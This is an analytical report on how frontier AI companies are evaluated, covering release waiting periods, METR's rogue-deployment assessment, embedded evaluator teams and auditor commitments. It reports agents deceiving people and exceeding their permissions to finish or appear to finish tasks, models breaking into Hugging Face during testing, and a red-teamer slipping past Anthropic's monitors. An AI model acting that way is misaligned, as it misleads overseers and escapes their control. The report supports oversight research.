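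Amodei's main aim is to slow the cycle in which AI models help build better ones. Häggström calculates that even if six generations of models each waited 14 days and progress stopped during every wait, the total delay would be 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop instead. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses an AI Futures model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts come from one model of a very uncertain process, but they suggest that the main benefit of a short wait has to come from what testers find during it.

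Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and delayed full internal use of another model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also paused general releases of new frontier models. The company says that no incident prompted the training delay, and that the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. The training delay is closer to what METR and AI Futures asked for than the Mythos delay was, because it addresses risks that exist before release.

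In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, rather than a fixed number of days of testing. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Testing time can then vary with the model, so a small update might need two days while a model that can run for weeks might need two months. A reviewer can refuse permission however long the tests have lasted.

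The reviewers need enough independence to say no when the company is in a hurry. A fixed wait offers some protection because nobody can shorten it to meet a launch date. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview had both a time limit and a decision at the end, but the reviewers still approved the model without finding its worst behaviour. A sensible policy would keep a model restricted for a minimum number of days, and after that until the reviewers are satisfied. The developer would also need a separate safety check before the first evaluation, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested.

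## METR's Frontier Risk Report: assessing a company instead of a release

Companies use and test their own models all year, so the dangers of internal use aren't limited to release dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment that wasn't tied to releases. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the result on 19 May.

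METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means (what harmful things they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

### What the companies supplied and what METR tested

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw reasoning. It also gave METR private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private details METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

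METR measured the agents' abilities with four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth, or anticipating an opponent.

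To assess motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had already done. It collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to tests of how a model tends to behave in invented situations. Relying on past incidents partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, since a model doing real work is less likely to suspect a test, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

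To assess opportunity, METR measured how well models did on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning. The most advanced models still needed to write it out for hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring the reasoning would probably work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring by playing the role of a harmful model. The tester got past the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the tester's notes.

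METR concluded that agents in these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Testing a single model could not support these conclusions, because they also depend on what the company would notice and do. Apollo Research likewise argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

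METR's executive summary gives no count of staff or person-days. The window was the period METR's conclusions cover, so its length doesn't measure the amount of work, although its 21 weekdays are close to the EU Code's twenty business days. METR published the report nine weeks after the window ended.

### Silent exits and redactions

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding.

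The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR needs the companies' cooperation, and these were concessions to them.

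In return, METR got more editorial independence than before. The companies could not block the public report, and METR sent them a draft one week before publication only as notice. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms seem reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but they make the report weak evidence about how the four companies compare with one another or with the rest of the industry.

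### What changes when testing follows a calendar

An evaluator who returns to the same company can reuse much of its earlier work. Suppose it takes 15 person-days to learn how a company uses and monitors its agents, and 10 to test a model. With five releases a year, an evaluator who starts afresh each time needs 125 person-days, while one who learns the company's systems only once needs 65, plus time to keep up with changes.

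Keeping a company assessment up to date may use up much of the effort it saves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. Someone now has to test the monitoring again to know whether the findings still apply.

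Assessing on a regular schedule also frees the evaluator from launch deadlines. METR could spend nine weeks on its private reports, disclosure approvals and final text because no product launch depended on them. The drawback is less influence over the company's decisions. An evaluator who finds something alarming three days before a launch can hope to delay it, but the same finding in a periodic assessment has no decision to influence unless the company has promised to make one.

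The results also go out of date. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026, about nine months after the first. If it keeps to that interval and takes two months to publish each assessment, the newest public one will be between two and eleven months old. With time horizons doubling every four to seven months, models after eleven months could complete tasks about three to seven times as long as the assessed models could. If assessments were quarterly with the same delay, the newest public one would never be more than five months old.

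Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff eight days after METR's window opened. Between the close of the window and early September, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face. METR had warned that the risk would grow within months, but such a warning can't replace testing the new models.

A company that knows the dates could also postpone a risky internal use until the assessors have left. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option, but recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits when something happens. Continuous assessment seems right for companies that may start using a new model in any month, although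 it takes far more labour than an annual visit.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its next company assessment, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Over those 57 weekdays, that comes to roughly 140 person-days, more than six times what the headcount-based audit rule might give a company with 3,000 people in scope. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

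All this went into answering one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the rate of improvement were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On Anthropic's version of a public capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4.

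The result bears on Anthropic's claim, made when it released Claude Opus 5.5, that AI had not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a doubling from all causes means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's claim may still be right, but the speedup from AI is much closer to a doubling than METR's five test tasks for that model could have shown.

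The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason to redact evidence about what makes AI research faster. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

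The same work produced a second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

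Reviewing a company's documents takes less work but can establish less, because a reviewer can show that an argument has a gap but usually can't find the evidence that would fill it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Its terms let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

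In October, METR proposed working with developers on three questions about their internal AI: how much it speeds up their research, as in the Anthropic assessment; whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and what internal incidents show about a model's alignment, including whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse.

### Embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

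Work like this requires evaluators to be inside the company for a long time. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

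A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If all six work full-time, that is about 500 person-days. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the lab's six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

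| Assessment | Staff | Duration | Subject | Company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | No figure given | Window of 16 February to 16 March | Rogue deployments | Silent exit; redaction of private information |
| METR at Anthropic, AI research | About 2.5 full-time | 12 August to 29 October | Acceleration of AI research | Redaction of non-public information |
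| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | 6 | Ongoing | Risk assessments | Certain redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Subversion of controls by models | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No figure given | 6 weeks from early December | OpenAI's alignment tests | Redaction; no results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz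 thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's restrictions limit what the public will learn from this work. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only on released models. The main reason for putting assessors inside a company is to study risks that exist before release, so this rule keeps some of the most useful findings from the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still get Transluce's full report.

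Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI's promise. OpenAI and Transluce both call the work a first step and intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### The White House deadline

The companies have also made a commitment to the US government. According to Anthropic, they pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

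As Anthropic and Reuters describe them, these commitments don't specify an amount of work, such as a number of auditors, person-days or visits, so a company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring one auditor for a week. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its part of the Accord. The deadlines also require the companies to hire auditors before they know which minimum standards their controls must meet.

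Illinois law is somewhat more specific than the White House deadline because it sets how often audits must happen. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision of SB 315 that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks.

### Dependence on the companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

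METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that, during the Anthropic assessment, one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

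METR has remained critical despite these ties. It published its doubts about Anthropic's February report and early warning threshold, and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. It also takes no payment from the companies, unlike the certifiers who audit management systems. But METR still needs access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. The abandoned check on computing supports Gyges' point about authority better than the social ties do, because a regulator could have insisted on finishing it.

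### Too few assessors, and access without evidence

METR's August-to-October work on one of the three questions in its proposal took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people. Keeping a team that size at each of the six companies with the December deadline would take 15 people, and covering all three questions would take 45 if the other two need as much work. METR is already working at Anthropic and OpenAI. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside METR that it and other independent organisations are "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

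AI companies could look for evaluators outside the small circle of specialists. Curi notes that many businesses evaluate AI for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. But Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations measure only performance and miss problems such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. New firms would ease the shortage and have fewer personal ties to the AI companies, but they would need time to learn to investigate a model that may be hiding something.

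Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the objection that even a qualified team can have access without learning much. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. At Anthropic, METR had far more time and data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

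Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. One of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo read a random sample of 30,000 internal tasks and found no attempt, it could rule out rates above about one in 10,000 tasks, but there could still be 100 attempts in a million tasks. At five minutes per task, reading the sample would take more than 300 of the team's roughly 500 person-days. Apollo will therefore probably have to rely on automated searches and spend some of its four months finding out what they miss.
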